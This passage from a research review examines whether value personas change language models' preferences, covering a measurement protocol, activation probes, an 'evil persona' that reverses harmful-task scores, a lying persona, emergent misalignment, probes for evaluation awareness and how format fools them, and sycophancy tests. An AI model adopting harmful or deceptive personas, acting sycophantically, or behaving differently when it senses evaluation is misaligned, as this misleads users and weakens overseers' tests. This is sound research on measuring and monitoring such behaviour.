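2. Write at least ten formats. Build each one by drawing at random from lists of question wordings, answer instructions, labels, option orders and persona wordings. Ask two people to check that the variants are equivalent, and publish the full list.
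3. Run every condition under every format. Make the control persona about as long as the test persona, and use the same response options throughout.
4. Repeat each prompt at the temperature that the claim concerns, and report the share of invalid answers in each condition. Check that the repeats are new responses. In Anand's study, a cache initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of repeats, which made the sampling noise appear to be zero.
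5. Calculate the persona effect separately for each format. Report the average with its confidence interval, the standard deviation across formats, and the number of formats in which the direction reverses. Use formats, not items or repeats, as the unit for the significance test.
6. Divide the average effect by the format standard deviation within each condition, and give both ratios if the conditions differ.
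7. For utilities, fit each persona separately under at least two formats. Report the correlations within and between personas before any correction for unreliability.
8. Adjust for the number of personas and outcomes tested, and repeat any unexpected finding with formats that played no part in discovering it.

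## Evidence from model internals and behaviour

A persona effect that passes every step of this protocol still has two possible explanations. The persona may have changed what guides the model's choices, or the model may be reliably following an instruction to answer in character. In either case, Gemma 3 27B would choose harmful tasks as Damien Kross, whatever the labels or order of the options. Testing more formats would strengthen the evidence for the effect but would not show which explanation is correct.

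If a persona changes what guides a model's choices, the change should also affect decisions that do not mention the persona's values, such as how much effort to put into a task, and should appear in the internal quantities the model normally uses to choose. A model that is answering in character need not show either effect. The distinction between the two cases is not sharp, because a character that shapes everything a model does is guiding its choices for as long as the prompt lasts. Researchers can still test how far a shift extends beyond the answers that first revealed it.

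### Reading preferences from activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to predict something of interest. Gilg and colleagues trained probes to predict the utilities they had fitted to the default assistant's choices between tasks:

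predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. On tasks left out of training, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Each prompt contained only one task, so the probe could not use the labels or option order of the original choices.

A probe could still do well just by recognising topics, since the default assistant ranks harmful requests last. To test this, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics, supplied a ready-made response that carried out each request, and read the probe at the end of the response. As a baseline, they trained a second probe on the output of a separate model that converts text into numbers. The baseline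 received the whole conversation, including the persona prompt, but not Gemma's activations.

| Average score for harmful tasks minus benign tasks | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

The probe's reversal suggests that Gemma represents the tasks Damien Kross prefers in partly the same way as those the assistant prefers. But the baseline, a text-only probe, moved about two fifths as far without access to a model playing a persona. Some of the probe's change may therefore reflect the text alone, such as how well a harmful response fits a prompt about cruelty. In another test, a prompt to lie even flipped the baseline's scores for true and false statements.

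The control persona, Aura, weakened the difference between harmful and benign tasks without reversing it, so a long persona prompt is not enough to cause a reversal. But Aura's prompt also states which tasks the persona likes, so it is not a strict control.

The reversal on harmful tasks appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. The evil persona shrank the difference without reversing it at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both points in Qwen. On political statements, by contrast, Qwen's readout reversed between a Democratic and a Republican persona, while Gemma's showed a large partisan difference under the Democratic persona and almost none under the Republican one.

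### Could the probe be measuring compliance?

Gilg and colleagues consider whether the probe might track compliance with the persona prompt instead of preference. They trained it without any persona prompt. They also tested prompts that left the model to resolve a conflict, such as "You hate cheese" followed by a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to disliking it. The probe picked out the matching task from 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma. These results are evidence against simple compliance, though Gilg and colleagues accept that they do not rule out every explanation based on instruction following.

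Training a persona into a model's weights removes the need for a persona prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B predicted the preferences of 11 versions trained this way better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. The probe used the best layer for each character, which makes it look somewhat better than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

Probes barely transferred between the default assistant and a sadistic persona trained into Qwen-3.5-122B. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Within their own versions of the model, the probes reached 0.94 and 0.71. Transfer between prompted personas was typically 0.4 to 0.7, but this was measured in Gemma, so the failure in Qwen could be due to the training or to the model. Testing a prompted sadist on the unmodified Qwen would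 help separate these explanations.

Even on Gemma, the personas share only part of their preference representations. The default assistant's probe correlated at 0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, higher than the −0.146 correlation between the two personas' utilities, but the probe explains only about 6% of the variance. Across pairs of prompted personas, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on and at 0.43 with those of the persona it was reading. A probe's failure to track a persona's preferences is therefore weak evidence that the persona has none of its own, since the model may represent them differently.

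### Playing a character without changing what is represented as true

Factual beliefs offer a comparison, because a persona can require a model to assert things it would otherwise treat as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They applied probes trained to separate true statements from false ones to outdated claims, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. When a system prompt assigned the persona, the model always identified itself as the character, but its internal representation of truth changed little.

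Training on 300 answers in character raised the outdated claims by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. A more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model broadly harmful, raised false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, models from these three kinds of training stood by false claims 14%, 62% and 56% of the time, respectively.

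Sturgeon and colleagues show that a model can stay in character with little change in what it represents as true. Its values might still change, since two people can agree on the facts and want different things. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the scores from Gilg and colleagues' preference probe reversed for true and false statements. A persona may therefore change which statements a model favours without changing which ones it represents as true, although the two experiments used different models and personas.

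### Probes have a noise floor too

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Researchers build these probes by comparing activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and built a probe from every pairing, which gave 36 probes per model, all based on the same tasks.

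Probes built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means they point in the same direction, compared with 0.37 for probes built from different wordings. Across four small Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models explained 0.8% of the variance in the probes' scores. Depending on the wording, the scores rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94) or fell (−0.82). Adding tasks could raise the reliability of a single-wording comparison only from 0.018 to 0.021, while adding wordings could raise it to 0.541.

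Probes can also respond to format rather than content. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a standard probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations when they were rewritten in a benchmark's format. The problem was fixed by training the probe on examples in which format and context varied independently.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found that probes separated three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to chance after correcting for the source of the question, the number of options and the length of the response. The drop is hard to interpret because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so correcting for the source would also remove any real difference between the types.

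The effect of format may be largely systematic. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured internal directions for 1,036 concepts in three models and found that a change of format moved many of them together. The concepts most sensitive to format mainly concerned how a model produces and presents a response, such as how verbose it is.

None of these studies tested preference probes, so they do not show how much format affects Gilg and colleagues' results. Comparing harmful and benign tasks in the same template cancels any format effect that adds the same amount to both scores. However, the evidence for the reversal comes from only one wording of the evil persona. The probe also depends on its training tasks. When Gilg and colleagues retrained it without one of the five source datasets, the similarity between the new and original probe directions fell as low as 0.705. Researchers could use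 a crossed design to vary the wording of both the persona and the questions used to estimate the utilities, and report how often the reversal recurs.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving the lives of animals, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

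The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese for writing competitions. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts in each pair differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

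Of the 8,400 judged pairs, 3,865 had a winner. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for these entries, and larger gaps in utility did not reliably increase the win rate.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
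| Instruction to make a special effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The effort instruction shows that the models could improve and that the judges could detect the improvement, although it significantly affected translation in only four of the seven models. The harmful outcomes show that text about a sponsor's plans can affect quality, but possibly by triggering the models' trained reluctance to help with harm. They therefore do not prove that the models took the sponsor's promises seriously.

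Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their results support this for the models and tasks they tested, apart from a possible small effect. But a preference can also guide behaviour without increasing effort. A model might consistently fund one policy over another when it controls the budget, and still write equally good essays whichever policy the sponsor supports.

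The models had no value persona at any stage, so the study does not show whether a persona's preferences would motivate them. The phrase "world-class" assigns the model a role, but it describes skill and could work simply as a request for better writing. A direct test would fit utilities with and without a persona, then offer the model outcomes that the two sets of utilities rank in opposite order. If the persona changes what the model works for, the model should write better entries for one outcome without the persona and for the other with it.

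### Testing personas through behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared personas' self-reports with their behaviour. They told 12 models to be agreeable or self-controlled, using three styles of persona prompt, and tested how well the presence of a persona could be identified from each measure. Self-reported agreeableness clearly indicated the agreeable persona, with standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. The coefficients for sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed, were only −0.05 to 0.32. Risk-taking in a card game did not indicate the self-controlled persona under any of the three prompt styles.

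These tasks assume that traits affect models as they affect people. A model with an agreeable persona might become more polite without giving way on moral questions, so the result does not show that the persona changed only the self-reports. Abels and colleagues found a mismatch between preferences measured with questions and choices in games. It appeared even in the final round, where planning ahead no longer matters, and was most consistent for the model's own payoff.

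Explicit instructions about priorities also have limited effects. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues used models' medical decisions to infer how the models weighed different errors. Many models were fairly coherent, but they had significant weaknesses in adopting the preferences a user specified.

Behavioural tests are also sensitive to format. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to ask 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, then gave them the task. For sycophancy, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 when measured in the same conversation but at −0.07 when measured in separate ones. The behaviour itself had changed, since under matched settings a model's sycophancy with the questionnaire in the conversation was unrelated to its sycophancy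 without it (a correlation of −0.02).

Persona prompts made the self-reports more stable across conversations, but the correlation between self-reports and sycophancy in separate conversations was still only 0.09. Kocielnik and colleagues chose the 30 personas for variety, and many may have had little bearing on the tasks. A stronger test would use personas with clear implications for the behaviour, start each task in a new conversation, and vary the wording of both the task and the persona.
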